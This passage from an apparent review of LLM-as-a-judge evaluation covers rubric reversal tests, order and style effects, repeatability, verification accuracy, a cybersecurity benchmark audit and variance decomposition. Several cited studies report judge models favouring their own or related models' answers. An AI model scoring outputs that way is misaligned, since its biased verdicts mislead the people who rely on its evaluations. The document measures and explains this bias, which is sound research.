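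Six open models with no reasoning step handled every clear case correctly, but they chose a winner in 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 conflicts. In all 577 choices that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the answers' positions, the judge had picked the answer that won more criteria, a method the rule had banned. With reasoning turned on, a smaller group of judges made 2 errors in 9,720 judgments of conflicts.

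Reasoning helps a judge follow a rule, but it can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 400 conflicts in which the rubric had no rule for resolving them and the model had to read the answers itself. In 29.8 percent of these conflicts, it didn't state the trade-off it had assumed. Readers of those verdicts couldn't tell that a different weighting, equally permissible under the rubric, could have reversed them.

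An evaluator can avoid this by publishing the weights and having a program combine the criterion scores. The verdict then follows exactly from the scores, but it may still differ from the one a particular person would give. Pan and colleagues show this with human ratings of pairs where one answer was ahead on some criteria and behind on none. The leading answer differed from a rater's overall choice in 0.6 percent of 2,707 comparisons when the criterion scores came from that same rater, and in 28.8 percent when they were averages from other raters.

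## Whether a model judge responds to the rubric

Weights fitted to a judge's verdicts show which criterion scores go along with a win, but not whether the criteria caused it. An experiment can test this directly. The verdict should change when a researcher changes a criterion so that an answer no longer meets it, and stay the same when the researcher changes something the rubric doesn't mention, such as the order of two answers.

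Suppose someone asks how to store fresh basil, and a model replies, "Stand the stems in a glass of water at room temperature. Don't put basil in the fridge, because the cold turns the leaves black." The table shows three invented criteria for this answer.

| Criterion | Relation to the first | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Advises against putting basil in the fridge | | Met |
| Tells the reader to keep basil out of the fridge | Same meaning | Met |
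| Advises putting basil in the fridge | Reversed | Not met |

A judge that gives the first and third criteria the same verdict must be wrong about one of them, so nobody has to mark the answer by hand to find the error.

### Reversing a criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two small open models, Gemma and Llama. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote a reversed version of each criterion. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, marked each answer against both versions.

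| The judge's two verdicts | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

In nearly all the failures, the judge marked both versions "not met". Some of these verdicts may be correct, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. The basil answer doesn't mention how long basil keeps, so it meets neither "correctly states how long basil keeps" nor "incorrectly states how long basil keeps". The researchers checked by hand that the reversed criteria had the opposite meaning, but that check wouldn't necessarily exclude such pairs.

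A second test varied the answer and kept the criterion the same. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet it and one to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7 percent of cases and both wrong in 17.8 percent. Tossing a coin for each verdict would make both figures 25 percent, so the judge responded to the answers, but only weakly. Mistral-7B may have failed to write some answers as instructed, although the researchers inspected them.

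Bagaria and colleagues also trained a text classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria, without access to the answers. Its accuracy, averaged over the "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 80 to 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for always guessing the same verdict. The researchers suggest that a criterion's wording may influence the judge regardless of the answer.

They acknowledge, however, that the result could arise because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most models write in plain language, but few ask for a child's weight before suggesting a dose. A classifier that learns which criteria answers usually meet could predict many of the verdicts of even a perfect judge. The text-only result is therefore poor evidence that the judge ignored the answers.

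The two reversal tests are more direct, but they cover only one judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, and an equally small model built the test pairs. They provide little evidence of how often the leading models of 2026 would fail.

### Renumbering the levels

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested newer judges by renumbering a rubric without changing its meaning. For example, a scale from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent" becomes a scale from 1 for "excellent" to 5 for "very poor". They converted each score s on the renumbered scale to 6 − s, so a judge that follows the descriptions should end up with the same score as on the original.

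Judges also change some scores when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues ran the original rubric twice. Their measure is

Δ = (share of scores that match when the original rubric is repeated) − (share that match after renumbering)

The table shows results for five of the seven judges on SummEval, a set of summaries.

| Judge | Match when repeated | Match after renumbering | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
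| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 look about equally robust to renumbering, but Gemma almost always gives the same scores when the scoring is repeated without renumbering, so renumbering accounts for most of its changes.

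Across the seven judges and five benchmarks, Δ was positive in 34 of 35 combinations and above 2 points in 30. The measure counts a change of one level as a full mismatch, so many small score changes can produce a large Δ. Rankings were often preserved, though. On BiGGen-Bench, which has a separate rubric for each task, five judges ranked the systems identically in both directions, but the rank correlation for GPT-4o-mini was only 0.29.

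Larger judges weren't reliably better. Qwen3.5's 122-billion-parameter version had a larger Δ than its 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks. GPT-5.4 did better than the older GPT-4o-mini on all five. Its Δ was zero on one benchmark and 15.5 points on another that uses a ten-point scale.

On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when scoring consistency, which means checking a summary's claims against the source text. They were most affected on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check something specific, but this doesn't explain why safety was among the most affected criteria on BiGGen-Bench even though its rubrics are fairly explicit.

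### Changing what a rubric rewards

A judge can reach the correct verdict under one version of a rubric for reasons unrelated to the rubric. Uyar's *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence* tests for this with groups of four rubrics: an original, two paraphrases and a version that should reverse the verdict.

The harder of Uyar's two tasks compares pairs of short biographies of the same person. Both biographies are true and differ in one fact, so only the rubric, which gives more weight to one of the two facts, can determine the winner. In one example, both give the person's occupation, but one adds that she worked in the field of happiness and the other that she worked in management. The original rubric rewards "happiness", and the reversed one rewards "management".

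The table shows results for 600 such groups. Each verdict already combines both orders of the two biographies.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original rubric | 78.3% | 72.7% |
| Correct on all four versions | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| Correct on the reversed version, if correct on the original | 74.0% | 42.9% |
| Correct on both paraphrases, if correct on the original | 89.6% | 77.5% |

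A judge that was right 78.3 percent of the time on each version independently would get all four verdicts right only 38 percent of the time. The third row is easier to interpret, because a judge that ignored the weights would score zero and one that guessed would score 50 percent. Llama scored 42.9 percent, which is lower than it would have scored by guessing.

Both judges did much better on Uyar's other task, where the rubric is an answer key and the reversed version changes the key. They were right on all four versions at least 97 percent of the time. Both judges are small models, but the contrast suggests that a judge may follow a clear answer key and still fail to apply weights when two answers are close.

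Uyar read 50 failures from each judge on the biography task and attributed 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's to the order of the biographies. Llama's choice changed with the order in 94.4 percent of comparisons, and Qwen's in 29.2 percent.

### Answer order and a judge's own answers

Order effects are generally smaller in more capable judges. The best evidence comes from *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of another bias, a judge's preference for its own answers. In the study, 20 models answered 100 questions and then judged pairs of answers in both orders.

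A good model may prefer its own answer because it's better. To separate this from bias, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10, and compared only answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Self-preference is then

β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is how often a model chooses its own answer in both orders. The baseline, ρ₀, is how often it chooses a designated answer in both orders when two other models wrote the pair.

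| Judge | Own answer chosen (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | Self-preference (β, in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 8.0% | −6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little difference. According to Yang and colleagues, more capable models aren't reliably less biased.

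The baseline also shows how much the order of the answers affects the judge's choice. If either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the designated one, ρ₀ is on average half the share of pairs in which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. That share is therefore about 84 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 54 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and 16 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. It is only 21 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, so capability doesn't guarantee consistency. These comparisons are difficult, because the two answers have nearly equal scores.

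Yang and colleagues intend β's baseline to remove a judge's general preferences about style and length, but the baseline is half the consistency rate, which is the same whatever those preferences are. If a model writes short answers and prefers short answers from anyone, it will often choose its own, and β will count this as self-preference. The quality matching is also imprecise. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal.

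Other studies find self-preference more consistently. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own answers, placing them an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. About an eighth of that gap could be an artifact of ranking, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down.

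*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compares each judge's preferences with human labels and with the preferences of six control judges. Most judges favoured answers from their own model or a related one more than both the human labellers and the control judges did. This design doesn't depend on other models to decide which answers are equally good.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that judges of text about images preferred related models in 9 of 12 pairings within the Qwen family. A panel that excludes the model being judged may therefore still favor it if a closely related model remains on the panel.

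### Length and style

A judge's preference for length is hard to isolate because longer answers often contain more information. Shortening answers in the Arena-Hard-Auto experiment, for example, may also have removed useful content. *PRIMEAPE* defines length bias as how much more often a judge prefers the longer answer than human raters do.

Style is easier to change on its own. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 research ideas from machine-learning papers and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each in several ways. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by adding detail, grand claims or confident wording. Others changed the substance by removing support or adding logical flaws. In a sample of the presentation-only rewrites, annotators judged that about 93 percent kept the original substance and about 90 percent were equal in quality.

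The table shows three measures for four general-purpose judges that were given no background literature. The first is the average absolute difference between a judge's scores for a restyled idea and for a plain paraphrase. The second is how often the judge scores a stronger version above a weaker one. The third is how often a plainly written strong version outscores a weak one with persuasive wording.

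| Judge | Score change from style | Stronger version scores higher | Plain strong version beats persuasive weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.31 | 51% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 | 86% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 2% | 1% |

The two larger judges' scores changed less with style, but the small Qwen model was better at recognising substance. A judge's scores can also change little because it gives almost everything the same mark. Ties count as failures in the other two columns, which may explain some of the low percentages.

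The first measure overstates the effect of style for two reasons. First, it includes random variation, because Ji and colleagues, unlike Kim and colleagues, don't subtract the difference between repeated scores of the same text. Second, style affected clarity the most of the five scoring dimensions, and when wordiness makes a text less clear, the rubric justifies a lower clarity score, though not a lower novelty score.

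These changes can affect which ideas a judge selects. Restyling changed 4.6 percent of the top 5 ideas and 15.9 percent of the top 30.

### Repeatability

A judge can give the same verdicts every time without following the rubric, for example by marking every criterion "not met". Repeatability tests therefore measure something different from the reversal tests.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. Each judge's median rate across questions was 6 percent or less, but more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20 percent.

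The study's answers were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so ordinary comparisons may be more stable. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between trials, so the 13.6 percent includes order effects as well as chance. GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions, but Yagubyan notes that the model's preference for its own answers could have contributed to this.

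Verdicts on single criteria tend to be more repeatable. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2 percent of criteria across eight runs.

Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, found even higher agreement in judges' verdicts but much less in their explanations. Four judges marked 320 texts for two human resources tasks up to 90 times each at temperature zero. Their yes-or-no verdicts agreed more than 99 percent of the time. When the criterion was a limit of 200 words, however, on average only 19 percent of a judge's explanations gave its most common word count. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and mark the limit as met both times.

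These verdicts may still be right, since a judge can miscount a text's words and still be correct that it is under 200. Shergadwala measured consistency, not accuracy. But the varying counts show that the judge's explanation is unreliable evidence for its verdict, which matters most when a text is close to the limit. For subjective criteria, a change in explanation is less worrying, because a judge can cite different sentences as equally good evidence of a motivational tone.

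### How often judges verify a criterion correctly

Researchers need reliable human verdicts to measure accuracy. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built RuVerBench to provide them. Each of its 2,458 checks pairs one yes-or-no criterion with either a research report or the record of an agent's coding work. Two groups of people marked every check independently. They agreed on 90.4 percent and settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

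The main measure is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria marked "met" + share of unmet criteria marked "not met")

A judge that always gives the same verdict gets 50 percent. The table shows five of the 18 judges and the average for the human annotators, with scores averaged over several types of criterion.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
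| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges match or nearly match the people, even though the comparison probably favours the people because their own marks helped determine the correct verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B is barely better than guessing on research reports, so its failures in the reversal tests are a poor guide to how stronger judges behave.

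Small error rates add up over a long rubric. If a judge is right 95 percent of the time on each of ten criteria and its errors are independent, it gets all ten verdicts right on 60 percent of answers. At 90 percent accuracy, this falls to 35 percent.

Coding records are harder partly because they are longer, averaging 49,400 tokens compared with 7,100 for the reports. The evidence may also be spread over many steps. In one simplified example, a user asks an agent for a secret key. The agent refuses, but mentions the confidential rule that forbids sharing it. The judge marks the criterion that the agent must not reveal its hidden instructions as met, because the agent refused to share the key.

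Peng and colleagues describe two main kinds of error. A judge sometimes accepts partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, and sometimes adds a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict with coding records but too lenient with research reports.

RuVerBench leaves out criteria with several faults that make rubrics ambiguous, such as subjective terms and bundled requirements. Its scores therefore measure how well judges apply clear criteria, and judges are probably less accurate on unfiltered rubrics.

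### How well the remedies work

Telling a judge to follow the rubric more closely has mixed results, as the table shows. The first two rows come from Uyar's biography task, the next two from Ji and colleagues' research ideas, and the last two from Yagubyan's repeated comparisons.

| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, Qwen2.5-14B | Correct on all four rubrics | 49.8% | 67.0% |
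| Stricter prompt, Llama-3.1-8B | Correct on all four rubrics | 21.7% | 13.2% |
| Prompt that warns about style | Plain strong idea beats persuasive weak one | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| Trained model that identifies style | Plain strong idea beats persuasive weak one | 55.4% | 89.9% |
| Temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini | Verdicts that differ from the most common one | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| Temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini | Verdicts that differ from the most common one | 13.9% | 7.9% |

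With the stricter prompt, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first biography in 99.4 percent of comparisons. On RuVerBench's coding records, a prompt that required explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Evaluators therefore need to test such a prompt on the judge they plan to use.

The trained model in the fourth row describes an idea's style to the judge before the judge scores the idea. This improved the judge's recognition of substance much more than it reduced the effect of style, which fell only from 0.57 to 0.50 points. The model learned from labelled examples of style, so it may help less with kinds of writing those examples don't cover.

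Swapping the order of two answers and combining the verdicts stops either answer from gaining a fixed advantage from its position, but it doesn't make the judge follow the criteria. Uyar combined both orders throughout, and the judges still failed many of the tests. Even among groups where the order never changed Qwen's choice, its accuracy was 21.7 points lower on all four rubrics than on the original alone. Swapping mainly helps by revealing which verdicts depend on order, so the evaluator can record a tie or ask a person.

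Kim and colleagues found that averaging scores from the original and renumbered scales was more accurate than using a single score in 17 of 21 combinations of judge and benchmark. This overstates the benefit of mixing the scales, because averaging any two scores can reduce random error. In 20 comparisons that used two scores each time, mixing the scales never clearly beat both alternatives, using the original scale twice and using the renumbered scale twice.

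Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments reduces random errors up to a point. On RuVerBench, most of the gain came within the first three to five votes. Yagubyan's judges needed 11 votes for a 95 percent chance of matching their own 50-vote majority. More votes can't correct an error the judge makes every time, because the majority is only the judge's usual verdict.

Judging each criterion in a separate call improves accuracy on long coding records. Every judge that Peng and colleagues tested was less accurate on these records when one call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. On the shorter research reports, the changes were small and mixed. Judging criteria separately may also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues report that it fell by an average of 31.5 percent when judges chose the better answer on each of five dimensions and the majority decided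 the winner.

None of these studies measures how much adjusting for length improves verdicts. Removing the whole effect of length would penalise answers that are longer because they are more complete, so *PRIMEAPE*'s comparison with human preferences is a more sensible target.

A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. In RuVerBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only about 16 percent of their errors on research reports and 21 percent on coding records, so a vote could correct many of them. But *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) found that majority votes by panels of 5 to 17 judges were wrong on 19 to 37 percent of items across five benchmarks. On some of these items, most of the panel agreed on the wrong answer.

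Ba and colleagues estimate the risk of error for each item from the judges' uncertainty, how well each judge's verdicts agree with the rest of the panel's, and how much the verdicts change with the order or rubric. On MMLU, the panel's error rate was 23.0 percent overall but 6.2 percent on the half of the items with the lowest estimated risk. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the error rate was 34.3 percent overall and 19.5 percent on the lower-risk half. People would still have to review the higher-risk half.

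Shergadwala recommends using code instead of a model judge for criteria that a program can check exactly. The study doesn't measure the improvement, but the case for using code to count words is strong, because a program gives the same count every time. Most rubrics also contain criteria that are harder to reduce to a rule. For example, Shergadwala classifies the use of active voice as objective but still assigns it to a model judge, because simple text patterns can't identify it reliably.

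## Measuring how much each factor contributes to a score

Experiments show that prompts, extractors and judges can each change a score, but the effect sizes are hard to compare across studies. A researcher who tries ten extractors on a weak model will probably find a larger effect than one who tries two on a strong model. To compare factors fairly, researchers can change one pipeline setting at a time for a fixed group of models, or vary several factors together and calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from each. They can also compare scores across benchmarks to see whether tests with different names measure different abilities.

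### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues audited every stage of the pipeline in eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which together contain 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. They ran two commercial models, four open general-purpose models and four open models specialised in cybersecurity.

They first compared the documentation of eight benchmarks with the released code and data, checking nine settings for each benchmark. The documentation matched the release on only 28 of the 72 settings. It didn't specify 36 and was inconsistent with the release on the other 8, so an evaluator who had only the documentation couldn't reproduce 61 percent of the settings. For example, CyberMetric's paper gives a temperature of 1.0, but its code never sets a temperature.

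The researchers then looked for faults that could change a score without any change in the model's ability. They found 15 kinds, and every benchmark had at least two. The table gives the largest effect of each kind and, where reported, the median. Effects are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

| Fault | Affected | Largest effect | Median effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all questions are of one type | 5 of 8 benchmarks | over 95% of questions | |
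| Wrong answers in the key | 7 of 8 benchmarks | 23.8% of 998 suspect questions | |
| Models misread a placeholder in the prompt | 4 of 10 models | 90.9 | 81.3 |
| Prompt suggests one answer when several are correct | 8 of 10 models | single answers to 33.0% of questions | 26.2% |
| Model's usual reply doesn't suit the template | 1 of 10 models | 48 | |
| Stop sequence ends the output too early | 1 of 10 models | 85.9 | |
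| Output limit is too low for the API | 1 of 10 models | 81 | |
| Code and paper use different sampling settings | 1 of 10 models | 40 | |
| Extraction rules disagree | 8 of 10 models | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Unreadable answers drop out of the total | 3 benchmarks | 99.8 | |
| Similar tasks score in opposite directions | 10 of 10 models | 5 ranks | 1 rank |
| Scores differ with examples or step-by-step prompts | 10 of 10 models | 40 | 7 |
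| Option probabilities and written answers disagree | 8 of 10 models | 40.9 | 2.8 |
| Similar tasks give credit by different rules | 10 of 10 models | 70 | 33.5 |
| Benchmarks calculate percentages from different totals | 2 of 8 benchmarks | 90.5 | |

Several of the largest effects come from runs that failed almost completely. SecEval limits answers to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The benchmark's code saved the error messages as answers, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 percent because some of the messages happened to contain the right letter. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4 percent.

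RedSage-Bench stops a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so it never reached an answer and scored zero. Without this stop sequence, and with enough room to finish reasoning, it scored 85.9 percent.

In another task, models match software vulnerabilities to types of weakness. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. It scored 100 percent because the benchmark dropped the unreadable answers from the total. Counting them as wrong would have given it 0.2 percent.

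The 90.9-point figure in the table does not come from a controlled comparison. CyberMetric's prompt asks for answers in the form "ANSWER: X", and Foundation-Sec returned nothing for 490 of the 500 questions. The figure is the gap between its score and the median score of models that handled the prompt, so some of it could reflect a real difference in knowledge.

### Why the maximums and medians differ so much

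The next table shows how two changes affected each model's score. The first was rescoring the same RedSage-Bench outputs with prefix match instead of exact match. The second was generating new outputs on CyberMetric with the sampling settings in its paper instead of temperature zero.

| Model | Prefix instead of exact match | Documented sampling instead of temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
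| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-4 | +43.5 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.3 | +24.5 | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| Primus-Nemotron | +1.8 | +11.4 |
| Primus-Merged | +79.7 | +40.0 |
| Foundation-Sec | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | +75.2 | −3.0 |

The matching rule changed scores by less than two points for six models and by at least 24 points for the other four, with a median change of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. Those four models usually gave a letter and then kept writing, and exact match rejects such answers. Sampling had a small effect on most models, with a median change of about 2 points, but Primus-Merged gained 40 points because it followed the required format more often.

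The maximum shows whether a setting could ruin a model's score. It tends to grow as researchers test more models, because each new model is another chance of a failure. The median is a better guide to what will happen to a typical model, but it depends on which models are included. The median of 81.3 points for the CyberMetric placeholder covers only the four affected models. If the other six lost nothing, the median for all ten would be zero.

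A small change in score between two matching rules doesn't prove that the score is sound. GPT-OSS scored 0.1 percent on RedSage-Bench with each of two matching rules, but 25.5 percent with a third rule that searches for the answer's letter.

### Rankings under a common setup

Berriche and colleagues also reran the models with one common setup, which used the same rules for every benchmark wherever the task allowed. Of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4 moved at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. In 35 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark, the model moved at least three ranks. The rank correlation between the original and common setups ranged from −0.47 on MMLU-CS, the computer security part of MMLU, to 0.73 on CyberMetric. All four specialised models fell three to seven ranks on MMLU-CS.

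The count of nine may be too low. GPT-5.4's failed SecEval run should have put it last on that benchmark, but the published table shows no change in its rank there.

Changes in rank can also make a difference look larger than it is. On CyberMetric, the original scores ranged from 1.0 to 96.8 percent, but those from the common setup ranged only from 85.2 to 96.2. A few points can move a model several places when ten models are that close. The researchers resampled the questions and found that nearly all of the larger moves kept the same direction, but they didn't rerun the models to measure chance variation in the answers.

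The common setup is one reasonable choice among others. It counts unreadable answers as wrong, gives no partial credit for related answers and scores written answers instead of option probabilities. GPT-5.4 extracts and grades the answers, although it is also one of the models tested. This probably had little effect, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 99.6 percent of its verdicts on the other nine models. The common setup also changes many settings at once, so the new rankings don't show which setting changed a model's rank.

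### Splitting the variation into components

Changing one setting at a time can miss the effects of combinations, such as a prompt that suits one model or a judge that favours one model. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, measures these effects with a crossed design, in which every model answers every item with every prompt and every judge marks every answer, ideally more than once. A statistical model then divides the variation in scores into variance components, each due to one factor or combination of factors.

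| Component | Meaning | Effect on the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models do better overall | This is the difference the benchmark is meant to find |
| Item | Some questions are harder for every model | None if both models answer the same questions |
| Prompt | Some wordings raise or lower every score | None if both models get the same prompts |
| Judge | Some judges are stricter with everyone | None if the same judges mark both models |
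| Model × item | A model does unusually well on certain questions | Shrinks with more items |
| Model × prompt | A wording suits one model | Shrinks with more prompts |
| Model × judge | A judge favours one model | Shrinks with more judges |
| Repeats | The score changes when nothing else does | Shrinks with more repeats, items, prompts or judges |

On their own, the item, prompt and judge components don't affect how models compare on the same test, but they do affect whether a model's score reaches a fixed pass mark.

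Running the same setup again measures only the last component. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated scores from three model judges and four versions of a prompt. Repeated runs of one judge and prompt agreed closely, with a coefficient of 0.91 to 0.94. But the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 when the calculation also allowed for a different judge or prompt. Five runs of the same setup raised it to 0.78, while four calls, using two judges with two prompts each, raised it to 0.88.

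In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied this kind of analysis to real benchmarks and found that the largest source of variance depends on the task. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three model judges marked 141 responses as safe or unsafe. Differences between judges, including differences specific to particular responses and prompts, accounted for 73 percent of the variance of the average score. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5 percent. On MMLU, which needs no judge, the questions accounted for 80 percent and prompts for less than 3 percent.

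That last figure depends on which prompts count as fair. Messing left out a fifth MMLU prompt because it didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before they gave a letter. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from under 3 percent to 70 percent. The cybersecurity audit has the same problem, because one broken setting can outweigh all the ordinary ones. A variance share is therefore meaningful only with a list of the prompts, judges and items used to calculate it.

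Other statistical models can separate these effects. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) estimates the quality of each answer separately from how a prompt's wording changes the judge's use of the scale.

### Why a judge can account for over 94 percent of the variance

In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench and marked all the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The paper attributes more than 94 percent of the variance in a model's average score over the whole benchmark to differences between judges, when the model answers each question once and one judge marks every answer. The results for GPT-5.2 show that this figure does not apply to individual scores.

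| Component | Variance of one score | Share | Variance of the 80-question average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.634 | 39% | 0.0079 | 2% |
| Repeated answers | 0.076 | 5% | 0.0009 | 0.3% |
| Judge | 0.339 | 21% | 0.3390 | 96% |
| Everything else | 0.564 | 35% | 0.0071 | 2% |

Averaging over 80 questions divides the other variance components by 80 but doesn't reduce the judge's component, because the same judge is lenient or strict on every question. Across the five models, judges account for 18 to 29 percent of the variance in single scores and 95 to 97 percent of the variance in averages.

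Even the higher figure doesn't mean that judges determine 95 percent of a ranking, because a judge that gives every model an extra point raises all the averages without changing their order. About 60 percent of the judges' variance is general leniency and about 40 percent comes from judges favouring some models over others, according to a rough calculation from the published averages for each judge and model.

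The winning model depended on the judge. GPT-5.2 came first when it was the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first when Llama 3.3 was the judge, and Gemini 3 Flash came first or tied for first with the other three judges. The three models were very close, though, averaging 8.75 for Gemini, 8.72 for GPT and 8.61 for Claude across all five judges.

Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each marks an equal share of the answers. This cancels out the judges' average leniency without extra calls. The researchers tested rotation by repeatedly drawing samples from their data with five judge calls per question. The top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51 percent of samples with a single judge, 27 percent when all five judges marked the same answer to each question, and 20 percent with rotation. Rotation can't remove a bias that all five judges share.

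### The smallest detectable difference

Variance components also show how large a gap between two models must be before chance and the choice of judge are unlikely to explain it. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) derives this for benchmarks with a model judge. If two models answer the same I items and the same J judges mark each answer R times, the error variance of each model's average is

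error variance = V(model × item) / I + V(model × judge) / J + V(model × item × judge) / (I × J) + V(repeats) / (I × J × R)

The gap between two averages has twice this variance, so the smallest detectable difference at the 95 percent level is

1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The model × judge term isn't divided by the number of items, so adding items can't reduce it. If scores run from 0 to 100 and this component has a standard deviation of 2 points (a variance of 4), the smallest detectable difference with one judge and unlimited items is 1.96 × √(2 × 4), or about 5.5 points. Averaging over four judges reduces the variance to 1 and the smallest detectable difference to about 2.8 points.

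The table adds two invented components to this example. The standard deviation is 20 points for model × item and, with one reading per judge, 15 points for the last two terms combined.

| Items | One judge | Four judges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 400 | 6.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 6.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited | 5.5 points | 2.8 points |

Marking 400 items with one judge takes as many calls as marking 100 items with four, and both give 6.5 points. Going from 400 to 1,000 items with one judge gains only half a point, while adding three judges at 400 items gains more than two points.

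The name "smallest detectable difference" is slightly misleading, because when the true gap is exactly 5.5 points, the observed gap will exceed 5.5 only about half the time. Replacing 1.96 with about 2.8 gives the gap that an evaluator has an 80 percent chance of detecting, which raises the figure for one judge from 5.5 to 7.9 points.

The formula also assumes that the claim is meant to hold for other judges. If an evaluator claims only that one particular judge prefers model A, that judge's preferences are part of the result, so the model × judge term is no longer error. Kishore likewise distinguishes claims about a fixed panel from claims about capable judges in general.

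### Measured limits on real benchmarks

Anand measured these components with about 350,000 judgments on a scale from 0 to 5. Nine judges scored answers to questions from MT-Bench and three other sets. The answers came from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). With 30 items, one judge and one run, the smallest detectable difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points. For MT-Bench's full 80 questions, it was 0.54 points. Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers and converted them to the same scale. The median improvement was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below 0.54.

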